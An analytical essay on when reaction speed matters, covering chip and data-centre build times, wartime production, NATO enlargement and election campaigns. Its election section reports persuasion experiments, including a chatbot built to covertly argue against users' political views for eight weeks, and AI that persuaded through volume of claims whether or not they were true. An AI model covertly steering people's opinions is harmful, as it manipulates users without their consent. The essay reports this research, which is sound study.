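A company that approves a chip plant in a day will still wait years for the chips. C.C. Wei, head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced chips, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Spending a week less on the decision would shorten that wait by less than 1%, whereas deciding a year earlier could put a company a year ahead.

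### How stocks grow

Factories, power stations, trained workers and stockpiles are all stocks, which a country or firm builds up over time. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, compare a stock to the water in a bathtub. Someone can open the tap instantly, but the tub takes time to fill, and some water leaks out, just as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete.

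Suppose country A has 100 factories and adds 10 a year, while country B has 40 and adds 20 a year. B is 60 behind and gains 10 a year, so it catches up in six years. If B starts a week late, it catches up two weeks later. Building 22 factories a year instead of 20 would let it catch up a year sooner.

Wear and tear makes the starting point less important. If a fifth of all factories wear out each year, A's stock moves towards 50 and B's towards 100, because at those levels each country builds as many factories as it loses. A's early lead then disappears even if B never reacts quickly.

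### What it costs to hurry

If a quick decision saves so little time, a firm can try to build faster instead, but it then faces *time-compression diseconomies*, the losses that come from squeezing the same effort into less time. In Dierickx and Cool's example, spending on research at a steady rate adds more to a firm's knowledge than spending at twice the rate for half as long. A firm that wants the same result in half the time must therefore more than double its rate of spending.

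The table uses invented numbers to show the time-cost curve of an imaginary chip plant whose total cost doubles whenever the building time halves.

| Building time | Total cost | Cost of each month saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | $10 billion | – |
| 24 months | $15 billion | $0.42 billion |
| 18 months | $20 billion | $0.83 billion |
| 12 months | $30 billion | $1.67 billion |

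On this curve, finishing a 36-month project one week sooner costs about $64 million. Approving the plan a week sooner saves the same week at no cost, but managers who normally deliberate for a month can save at most a month this way.

Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018), in *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, attribute the extra cost of building up faster partly to cycle times and to limits on how much an organisation can absorb at once. A plant with 100 experienced engineers may be able to train 50 newcomers properly but not 500. Dierickx and Cool note that many kinds of accumulation do not cost more when done faster. For instance, a firm buying standard machines from a supplier with plenty in stock may pay no more to get them all this month.

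### Aircraft production in the Second World War

The Second World War shows how long a build-up can take even when governments are desperate to hurry. The table gives historians' approximate totals for aircraft built, in thousands.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 26 | 16 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| 1942 | 48 | 25 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| 1943 | 86 | 35 | 26 | 25 | 17 |
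| 1944 | 96 | 40 | 26 | 40 | 28 |

Over the four years, the three Allies built about 469,000 aircraft, while Germany and Japan built about 151,000. Counting a four-engined bomber the same as a small fighter understates the American share of the effort.

President Roosevelt called for a capacity of 50,000 aircraft a year in May 1940, nineteen months before Pearl Harbor. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941, completed the first bomber there in autumn 1942 and did not reach a rate of about one an hour until 1944. Britain had begun adding "shadow factories" run by car makers in 1936. In 1940 it built about 15,000 aircraft, while Germany, which had a larger economy, built about 10,000.

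We can estimate how much these early decisions mattered by supposing that the whole American programme had run late. A week's delay would have meant about 1,850 fewer aircraft by the end of 1944, a loss of 0.7% of four years' output. A year's delay would have meant about 84,000 fewer, a loss of a third, and cut output in 1942 from 48,000 to 26,000. Even with a year's delay, the Allies would have built two and a half times as many aircraft as Germany and Japan.

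Quick decisions had more effect on how governments used existing factories than on how fast they built new ones. In the summer of 1940, British ministers gave priority to a few types of aircraft, and monthly fighter output roughly doubled between April and July. The increase mattered in the Battle of Britain, but it was possible only because the factories and half-finished aircraft already existed.

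Germany more than tripled its aircraft output between 1941 and 1944, but by 1944 it was short of fuel and trained pilots. An air force with twice as many aircraft gains little if it has no more pilots, and experienced pilots take longer to produce than fighter aircraft. Dierickx and Cool call this kind of dependence between resources the interconnectedness of stocks.

### Chip plants, data centres and grid connections

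Companies building AI infrastructure face similar waits. The durations in this table are measured between different start and end points, so they show how long each kind of project takes but don't allow an exact ranking.

| Project | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plant in Taiwan | Permits and design | Handover | 19 months |
| Chip plant in the US | Permits and design | Handover | 38 months |
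| Chip plants worldwide, 1990–2020 | Groundbreaking | Production | 682 days (average) |
| Very large AI data centres | Construction | Operation | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years |
| US power plants and storage opened in early 2026 | Request to join the grid | Operation | 4.8 years (median) |

The Taiwanese figure comes from *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, by Exyte, which builds chip plants. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that Exyte attributes the longer American time to permits and to builders not working around the clock. The worldwide average comes from a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. TrendForce, a market research firm, gives CSET's averages as 736 days for the United States and 654 for Taiwan. The gap is only 13%, which suggests that much of the American delay comes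 before groundbreaking. CSET's *No Permits, No Fabs* also attributes part of the delay to permitting rules.

A government could therefore save more than a year by changing its rules, but a chip company could not save that much just by deciding faster. Spending more would not let a rival avoid the wait either. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter* quotes Wei as saying "it is not money to help you to compete". Customers need two to three years to design a complex chip for a new manufacturing process, and another one or two to get it into mass production.

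Like the British ministers in 1940, TSMC can raise output sooner by using what it already has. It is converting equipment from an older process to make more of the 3-nanometre chips that AI companies want. New plants for those chips will start volume production only in 2027 and 2028.

Data centres are built faster. The range in the table comes from the research institute Epoch AI, as reported in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), the largest take under two years to go from empty land to operation. Supplying electricity can take longer. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) reports that a typical American power project that opened in 2024 did so 55 months after asking to join the grid, up from 22 months for one that opened in 2008. The latest figure, from Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026),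 is down from an earlier 5.5 years. These waits are for power plants and storage, and include only projects that were built. The American Public Power Association reports that 13% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025.

Data centres have their own queues for grid connections. MEED's *AI is creating a grid capacity problem* says that developers can wait seven to ten years in Europe's main hubs, such as London and Frankfurt. The International Energy Agency estimates that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

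Some American developers avoid the queue for grid connections by generating electricity from gas on site. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, so a developer that needs 1,000 megawatts would have to install 1,300 to 1,700. Because gas turbines are in short supply, the IEA doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster for data centres at scale.

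### Why Huawei's Horinger site is so far behind

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. The Chinese technology company Huawei fills it with its own Ascend chips. Using chip sales and satellite images of cooling equipment, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s, a chip the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate's 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 13% of Colossus 2.

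Colossus 2 also went up much faster than Horinger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to February 2025. The site had 239 megawatts of computing equipment running by October 2025 and 946 by June 2026. Its owner had a head start because it built next to an existing building. It also put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. At Horinger, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building opened 20 months later. By August 2026 the site had 170 megawatts running.

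Colossus 2 has roughly fourteen times Horinger's computing capacity because its computers use about 5.6 times as much power and get about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. If Horinger had chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, its present power would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, still only 18% of the American site's total.

Horinger is smaller because China lacks chips, not electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's huge expansion of power generation as its advantage over the United States. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's entire output for the year would not match Colossus 2.

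For now, the main constraint on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. American export controls restrict its supply, and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to mass-produce it. By 2028, the weaker performance of Huawei's processors should matter more, because the controls also keep China from buying the machines that print the most advanced chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

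If Huawei had opened Horinger's buildings a year sooner, it would have had to take chips from its other sites to fill them. Acting early did help Huawei get memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory left over from a stockpile built up by the end of 2024, plus memory smuggled in 2025, could be enough for about 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026. The chance to buy a scarce part can disappear within months, so a company that takes a year to decide may miss it. But once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will depend on how much memory Chinese factories can make.

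### Drones in Ukraine

Quick responses matter more in production when an opponent can make the product obsolete. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that control small drones, so manufacturers keep changing frequencies, software and components. In 2024 Russian units began using drones controlled through a long trailing optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect, and Ukrainian manufacturers followed.

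Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enemy changes its jamming every eight weeks and each change makes the current drones useless. A workshop builds 1,000 drones a week and needs two weeks to adapt, so it produces useful drones for six weeks out of eight, an average of 750 a week. A factory builds 2,500 a week but takes six weeks to adapt, so it averages only 625. If the factory adapted in five weeks, it would average about 940 and overtake the workshop. Reaction time therefore determines which of them supplies more useful drones, even though the factory builds far more in total.

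A large stockpile would not protect the factory, because one change in jamming could make all of it useless. Dierickx and Cool argue that a lead in any stock is extremely hard to keep when the stock loses value quickly and building it up quickly is expensive.

The response windows here are still weeks long. If the workshop cut a one-day approval to a minute, it would gain about 18 useful drones a week, or 2.4%. It would gain more from hearing about the new jamming sooner, or from a design that lets soldiers replace the radio at the front.

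### Could industry itself grow much faster?

All these build times assume that people do most of the work. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describe a possible *industrial explosion*. AI would first make factories more productive by directing human workers better. Robots would later take over the physical work, including building more robots and the factories that make them. Since each new robot could help build more, growth would no longer depend on how quickly the human workforce expands.

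Those 19-month chip plants in Taiwan support part of this argument. Builders there take half as long as in the United States under the same laws of physics, so much of the American time must be avoidable. Robots that work at night could save some of it. An industry can also grow fast even if each plant takes a long time to build. If each plant took three years to build, but the industry had ten times as many plants at the end of every three-year period, its capacity would double about every 11 months.

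The strongest objection is that AI and robots would not speed up everything a factory needs. Once labour is plentiful, growth depends on whatever remains scarce, just as research is limited by experiments that take a fixed time. An industry can build ten plants at once only if it can get ten plants' worth of equipment, electricity and permits. TSMC is already trying to get earlier deliveries from its suppliers and still expects chips to be very scarce through 2027. The wait to connect to the American grid more than doubled between 2008 and 2024 despite great improvements in computing. Robots could make more turbines and chip-making machines, but somebody would have to build the factories for those first.

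This objection is persuasive for the first years, when robots would still depend on today's suppliers. It is weaker later, because robots could in time build nearly all of the supply chain, and a government that feared falling behind might waive permit requirements. Nobody has run an industry this way, so the eventual doubling time is very uncertain.

That doubling time determines how much a delay costs. If two sides grow at the same rate and one starts late, it stays behind by a constant percentage:

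| Output doubles every | Cost of starting an hour late | Cost of starting a week late |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth a year) | 0.0003% | 0.06% |
| Year | 0.008% | 1.3% |
| Month | 0.09% | 15% |

Even if output doubled every month, people could take an hour over a single decision and lose almost no output. Repeated stops would reduce output far more. If one side's factories waited an hour for approval after every ten hours of work, they would complete about 10.9 doublings in a year, compared with 12 for a rival that never stopped. If both sides started with equal output, the slower side would end the year with less than half its rival's output.

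## Are alliances and elections won by the side that reacts faster?

Joining an alliance or winning an election depends on the consent of other people, who may take months to give it however quickly a government or candidate acts. The alliance's members have to agree to admit the government, and the candidate has to wait for polling day. But sometimes there is little time to respond, such as when a crisis is about to become a war or a false story spreads on the eve of a vote.

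### Why allies believe a promise

Any government can promise to defend another country, whether or not it means it, so a potential attacker learns little from the promise alone. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a commitment believable. They can *sink costs* by spending money they won't get back, for instance on mobilising troops. Or they can *tie their hands* by making the commitment publicly, so that people at home will punish them if they back down.

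Suppose a promise to defend an ally is worth $10 billion, if believed, to a government that would keep it, and $3 billion to one that would not. If stationing troops on the ally's territory costs $4 billion, only the first government will pay for it, and a potential attacker can tell the two apart. If it costs $2 billion, both will pay, and the attacker can't tell which would fight. AI that made the deployment much cheaper could therefore make it less convincing.

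Tying hands works by attaching a penalty to backing down. If a leader would lose 6 units by going to war and 8 by breaking a public pledge, the leader will fight. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

Some costly signals are quick to send. A president can make a pledge in a ten-minute speech, and troops can move within days. Alliances can also form quickly when the two sides obviously need each other. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and 20 days later Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to fight Germany together.

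Other costs are spread over years. In a model by the political scientist James Morrow, an alliance makes two states better at fighting together and imposes costs on both in peacetime. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two mechanisms to Fearon's, including costs paid in instalments. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the costs were high. A staff officer with AI might plan a joint exercise in an afternoon, but the crews still need weeks to carry it out, and a government cannot show in its first month that it will keep a garrison abroad for ten years.

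According to *American Alliances and the Long Peace*, the average alliance lasts about eleven years. An extra week of deliberation before signing is about 0.2% of that time.

### How Finland and Sweden joined NATO

Finland and Sweden stayed outside NATO throughout the Cold War. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, public opinion in both countries changed within weeks, according to JURIST's *EU dispatch* (2023). Finland's parliament backed an application by 188 votes to 8. Both countries applied on 18 May, 83 days after the invasion.

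All 30 existing members then had to ratify each country's accession. The dates below come from the NATO Parliamentary Assembly (NATO PA), the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty* and the Congressional Research Service's *NATO Enlargement to Sweden and Finland* (2024).

| Step | Date | Days after application |
|---|---|---|
| NATO leaders invite both countries | 29 June 2022 | 42 |
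| Allies sign the accession protocols | 5 July 2022 | 48 |
| US Senate approves both, by 95 votes to 1 | 3 August 2022 | 77 |
| 28 of the 30 allies have ratified Sweden's protocol | 14 October 2022 | 149 |
| Finland joins | 4 April 2023 | 321 |
| Turkey ratifies Sweden's protocol | 26 January 2024 | 618 |
| Hungary ratifies and Sweden joins | 7 March 2024 | 659 |

Most NATO governments acted quickly on Sweden's application. Canada and Denmark ratified its accession protocol on the day they signed it, and Iceland, Norway and Britain did so within three days. But 510 of the 659 days Sweden waited to join, or 77%, came after 28 allies had finished ratifying, when only Turkey and Hungary were left.

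Finland and Sweden offer something close to a controlled comparison, which is rare in politics. They applied to join NATO on the same day, and 28 allies treated them much alike, yet Finland joined 338 days sooner. The difference came from how Turkey viewed each country. Turkey accused Sweden, and to a lesser extent Finland, of supporting Kurdish and other groups it regards as terrorist. OSW's *Finland becomes NATO's thirty-first member state* (2023) reports that President Erdoğan ruled out ratifying Sweden's membership after anti-Turkish demonstrations and the burning of a Koran in Stockholm in January 2023. In March, Turkey agreed to deal with the two applications separately. The Arms Control Association's *Turkey, Hungary Ratify Finland's NATO Bid* (2023) records that Hungary's parliament approved Finland's bid by 182 votes to 6 and that Turkey's parliament approved it three days later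 by 276 to none.

Sweden passed new anti-terrorism legislation, and in July 2023 Erdoğan agreed to move ahead with its accession to NATO. Turkey's parliament took another six months to approve it. Erdoğan had publicly linked that approval to the purchase of American F-16 fighters, and the Biden administration notified Congress of the sale once Turkey had ratified. Hungary resented past Swedish criticism of its government. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a defence agreement that included four Swedish-built Gripen fighters may have helped win Hungary's approval.

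If Sweden had applied to NATO the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, it could have saved at most 82 days, and perhaps none, since Turkey would still have made the same demands. Better advice might have saved more time. If an AI adviser had found a package that satisfied both governments in autumn 2022, and everyone had accepted it, Sweden could have joined more than a year sooner. Swedish officials could have spent a week considering that advice and still gained almost all of that time.

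Waiting to join NATO was risky for the two applicants because its promise of mutual defence did not yet cover them. NATO and the United States held more joint exercises with them during the wait, partly to reassure them. These exercises were possible because both applicants had worked with NATO for decades and already had forces that could operate alongside its own.

### Offers that have to arrive before a deadline

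NATO's leaders were due to meet in Madrid at the end of June 2022, which set a deadline for inviting Finland and Sweden to join. Turkey would not let the process start until the two countries addressed its security concerns, and the three governments reached an agreement in time for the summit. If the negotiators had needed another week, they would have missed the summit, but the leaders could still have issued the invitation later.

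A missed deadline can do far more harm in a military crisis. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, sent a long letter proposing a settlement, and the Americans took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode it. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed an answer the next day. Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Moscow radio on 28 October. The following year, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line.

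Suppose a government has 24 hours to answer a message and spends twelve of them on transmission and decoding, which leaves its leaders twelve hours to decide. A direct line and machine translation would give them almost the whole day, so faster message handling gives people more time to think. A government that uses AI only for advice can get this benefit in full. An autonomous agent could save the remaining hours by replying itself, but the recipient would then have to ask whether any leader stood behind the offer. Under Fearon's reasoning, leaders who have not made a pledge themselves have not tied their hands, so the agent's fast reply might be less credible than one the president sends that afternoon.

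For an alliance or a day-long crisis, relying on people to carry out an AI's advice is little disadvantage, and their personal commitment helps make a promise believable. This would change if the deadline were a few minutes, because leaders might not have time to read an offer.

### Elections and the fading of persuasion

Both sides usually know an election's date in advance, so neither can win by finishing early. Campaigns need to recruit volunteers, raise money and find their supporters months before the vote, but they need to reach undecided people late enough that the effect hasn't worn off when they vote.

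Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, measured how fast the effect of campaign ads wears off. In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let them randomise the volume of its television ads and the start dates of its television and radio ads in 18 Texas media markets. Interviewers surveyed voters in each market every day. *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, puts the average gain at 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when television ads ran. The effect was close to zero (−0.17 points) a week later. The radio ads had no significant effect.

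J-PAL calculates that the heaviest advertising schedule would cost about $3 million a week and could win over 700,000 voters, at less than $5 each. That gain might be gone a week or two later. If advertising had the same effect in any week, a campaign that could afford only one week of it should choose the last week before the vote. The experiment covered one incumbent's campaign, well before the vote, so the effect may fade at a different rate in other campaigns or closer to the vote. In the 2000 presidential election, some of the effect of advertising lasted at least six weeks.

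When an attack ad's effect fades fast, a quick reply is less valuable early in a campaign and more valuable near the end. Suppose an opponent's ad moves voters for a week. If it runs a month before the election, a campaign that never answers loses little. If it runs six days before, a reply after one day leaves five days to repair the damage, while a reply after four days leaves two. A campaign can write, approve and film a reply within a day, especially if it uses AI for the draft and has already bought the airtime.

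Early voting means a campaign has no single deadline for persuading voters. In Ohio, people were already casting ballots for the November 2026 midterms on 9 October, 25 days before election day. A campaign that saves all its persuasion for the last week cannot influence anyone who has already voted.

### AI against expert persuaders

Conversations may persuade people for longer than advertisements do, and AI has become very good at persuading people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or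 an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people recruited online by 8.2. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

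Hackenburg and colleagues also tested how much of AI's advantage depended on speed. They used the AI that had beaten the debaters to coach 43 of them, and added a version of the AI that had to write messages about as long as a person's and wait about as long between them. The table compares each with the unrestricted AI in the same experiment.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay per message | Effect on opinion |
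|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | Baseline |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points less |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points less |
| AI at human length and delay | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points less |

When the AI had to send shorter replies and send them more slowly, it only tied the coached debaters. This does not show that quick replies win arguments, because length and speed changed together. The experiment did not include an AI that sent 294 words after waiting 92 seconds, which would have separated the two effects.

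Other evidence points to the amount of information as the explanation. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one, and across all groups the number of claims closely predicted the shift in opinion. Whether the claims were true made little difference. People exchanged about as many turns with the slower AI, so the delay did not drive them away. But Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to think of objections.

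The experimenters disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters had to type every word during the conversation. In an advice-only campaign, a volunteer could ask AI for a long reply, read it and send it a minute later. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, that volunteer should be almost as persuasive as an autonomous agent. Nobody tested this arrangement, and it is more worth testing than another contest between AI and champions.

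Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. If AI's effect had faded at a steady rate over ten months, it would have halved about every three and a half months, and a conversation a month before an election would keep about four-fifths of its effect by election day. But two measurements cannot establish that the rate was steady, and much of the loss may have come in the first few weeks.

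### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The people in those experiments had agreed to talk to a stranger about policy, and spent a median of 14 minutes doing so. Most voters have not agreed to have such a conversation with a campaign. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements among 19,145 people, but it also relied on survey experiments.

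Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a more natural setting. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

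The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36, so the second was about eleven times as large. The covert chatbot could respond instantly for eight weeks, but it had to wait for people to bring up the policy. The experiment covered only one policy. The open conversation also came at the end, so its 21-point effect might have faded later.

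Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign's report from the 2026 midterms that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted answered its AI texts. Even if everyone who answered moved by 21 points, average opinion among the targeted voters would shift by only about 0.36 points, assuming nobody else moved.

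Tadepalli also notes that Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, but the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI had produced a large late swing towards the Republicans, the polls should have underestimated them instead. This is good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one, because a four-point polling error can easily hide a one-point gain.

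### False recordings released just before a vote

Even an immediate response to a false story can come too late. Two days before Slovakia's September 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-European party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both quickly said it was fake. But *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (Schneier on Security, 2023) explains that the recording came out during a 48-hour period when Slovak media and politicians are supposed to stay silent, so it was hard to debunk widely. The recording also fell outside Meta's policy on manipulated media, which covered only video.

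Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, doubt that the deepfake swung it. Šimečka had led in the exit polls, but many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and refused to talk to them, so the polls probably understated Fico's support. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Pro-Russian websites had been building an audience for such stories for more than a decade. De Nadal and Jančárik do not estimate how many votes the recording changed, so it may still have had some effect.

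A faster reaction would not have helped Šimečka either, because he denied that the recording was genuine almost at once. A denial also does little to persuade people who don't trust the person making it or the newspapers that report it. The recording appears to have circulated widely on pro-Fico channels on Telegram, a messaging service, and several prominent politicians shared it. To do better, Šimečka would have needed more trust beforehand, or election rules that let the media report a denial.

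Reaction speed could decide a very close election if voters did believe the denial. Suppose a fake recording appears as the polls open, and a candidate who would otherwise win by 500 votes loses 200 votes an hour until a denial spreads. If that takes two hours, the candidate loses 400 votes and still wins. If it takes three, the candidate loses 600 votes and is defeated. An advice-only campaign can respond in time, since the candidate knows at once whether the recording is real and needs only minutes to approve a statement. It should decide beforehand who will issue the statement and which journalists and platforms to call, because having to find its lawyer first may take up the three hours.

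Similar fakes circulated before the 2026 midterms, but they left more time to respond. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) reported on 23 October that US intelligence attributed the celebrity deepfakes to Russia. On 28 October, six days before the election, MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) described videos that misused real people's names and photographs to smear two Democratic Senate candidates. Six days is long enough to investigate a video and publish a correction, although a correction cannot change votes already cast.

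### How many conversations can a campaign hold?

Autonomous agents have a clearer advantage in how many people they can talk to at once. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns are using AI agents that can hold thousands of text conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, uses them although he is "personally pretty against AI".

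This is a difference in rate of output. Suppose a volunteer checks every message that AI drafts. Reading a 294-word message takes about 74 seconds at an ordinary pace, so a conversation with six replies takes a little over seven minutes, and one volunteer can manage about 65 in an eight-hour day. An agent that holds 5,000 conversations a day does the work of about 77 volunteers. Reacting instantly to each new draft would not help the volunteers get through more conversations, because they would still have to read it.

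The campaign could ask for shorter drafts, or let volunteers approve standard answers in advance and check only the unusual ones. It also needs only enough volunteers to handle the voters who reply. If a congressional campaign texted 300,000 voters and 1.7% answered, it would have about 5,100 conversations, or 78 days of work for one volunteer. Six volunteers could finish in 13 days. At the same reply rate, a national campaign that texted 150 million voters would need about 39,000 volunteer-days. An advice-only campaign of that size would be at a serious disadvantage unless it had a large organisation ready before it sent the texts.

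## Can a fast win settle a slow contest?

The main objection to sorting contests by timescale is that a fast contest can decide a slow one. A country may have more factories and better allies than its rival and still lose a war because a surprise attack wrecks its army in the first week. If that happened often, a side that reacts slowly could not rely on its other strengths, because it might lose before using them.

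A fast win can affect a slow contest in four ways. The winner can destroy what the rival has built up, steal it, or seize something that is hard to take back. The fast contest can also set off an escalation that nobody has time to stop.

### Destroying or stealing what a rival has built

Destruction settles a contest if the attacker can use it to get a lasting result before the victim replaces what it lost. Suppose an attack destroys 600 of a country's 1,000 aircraft, and the country can get 50 new ones a month. An attacker that can win the ground war in a month will face only 50 replacements. If the attacker needs two years, the country will replace all 600 aircraft in the first year.

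The victim of an attack recovers faster if it has reserves that the attack missed, factories beyond the attack's reach or allies that send equipment. Retaliation can also make a successful attack ruinous for the attacker, especially if the victim has nuclear weapons that survive the attack.

Stealing research results leaves the victim with its own copy, so theft can narrow a lead but cannot set the leader back. Suppose a laboratory is 12 months ahead of a rival that makes progress half as fast, and the rival steals eight months' worth of results. The gap falls to four months' work, then grows by half a month every month, and is back to 12 after 16 months. The rival would keep the whole gain if it advanced as fast as the laboratory, or if it could go on stealing, for example through a spy who stays in the laboratory's network for a year.

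The thief also needs whatever the stolen documents do not supply. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved a year or two. Finding uranium and building reactors still took Soviet engineers most of the four years.

### Seizure and escalation

A quick seizure lasts if the previous owner is unable or unwilling to do what it takes to reverse it. Argentina captured the capital of the Falkland Islands in a day in April 1982, but Britain had a navy strong enough to respond. It sent a fleet and recaptured the islands 73 days after the invasion. Russia took Crimea within a month in 2014. Ukraine was too weak to take it back and no ally would fight to do so, and Russia still held it when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine eight years later.

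Escalation can happen even when neither side wants it, but only if responses come faster than leaders can stop them and each is larger than the last. Suppose two automated forces answer each other every ten seconds, and leaders need half an hour to order a halt. That leaves time for 180 responses. If each is 5% larger than the one before, the last will be about 6,500 times the size of the original attack, although real forces would run out of missiles first. If each is 5% smaller, the responses will shrink by half in under two and a half minutes. A limit on the size of automatic responses, set in advance, can therefore prevent a disaster even if nobody can react in time.

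### June 1967 and December 1941

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli jets flew low over the Mediterranean and attacked Egypt's airfields. Israel had planned the operation for years and kept only about a dozen fighters at home. The pilots arrived after Egypt's dawn patrols had landed, and bombed the runways so the parked aircraft could not take off. A Jordanian radar station detected the jets and sent a warning, but the Egyptians had just changed their codes and could not read it. Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm a jet in about ten minutes, so each jet flew several missions. Within hours Egypt had lost roughly 300 aircraft, most of its air force.

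The Egyptian army in the Sinai desert then had to fight without air cover. Israeli troops reached the Suez Canal on the fourth day, and the war ended on the sixth.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 was also a tactical success. In about two hours, 353 aircraft from six carriers sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour and destroyed 188 American aircraft, while Japan lost 29. But the Pacific Fleet's three carriers were elsewhere, and the attackers left the fuel tanks and repair yards intact. The United States later returned six of the eight battleships to service. American factories could replace 188 aircraft in less than three days at their average 1941 production rate.

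Japan used the time it had gained to seize Malaya, the Philippines and the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Its leaders hoped that the United States would accept these conquests rather than fight to reverse them. But the attack on Pearl Harbor united Americans behind the war, which Congress declared the next day with one dissenting vote.

| Condition | Israel, 1967 | Japan, 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack destroyed | Air cover that the Egyptian army needed that week | Battleships and aircraft, but no carriers |
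| Next step | A ground attack already prepared | No way to reach American factories |
| How the victim could recover | Soviet deliveries over months | Repairs and its own industry |
| What victory required | Winning a short war in the Sinai | American leaders giving up a war they could win |
| Length of the war | 6 days | 3 years and 9 months |

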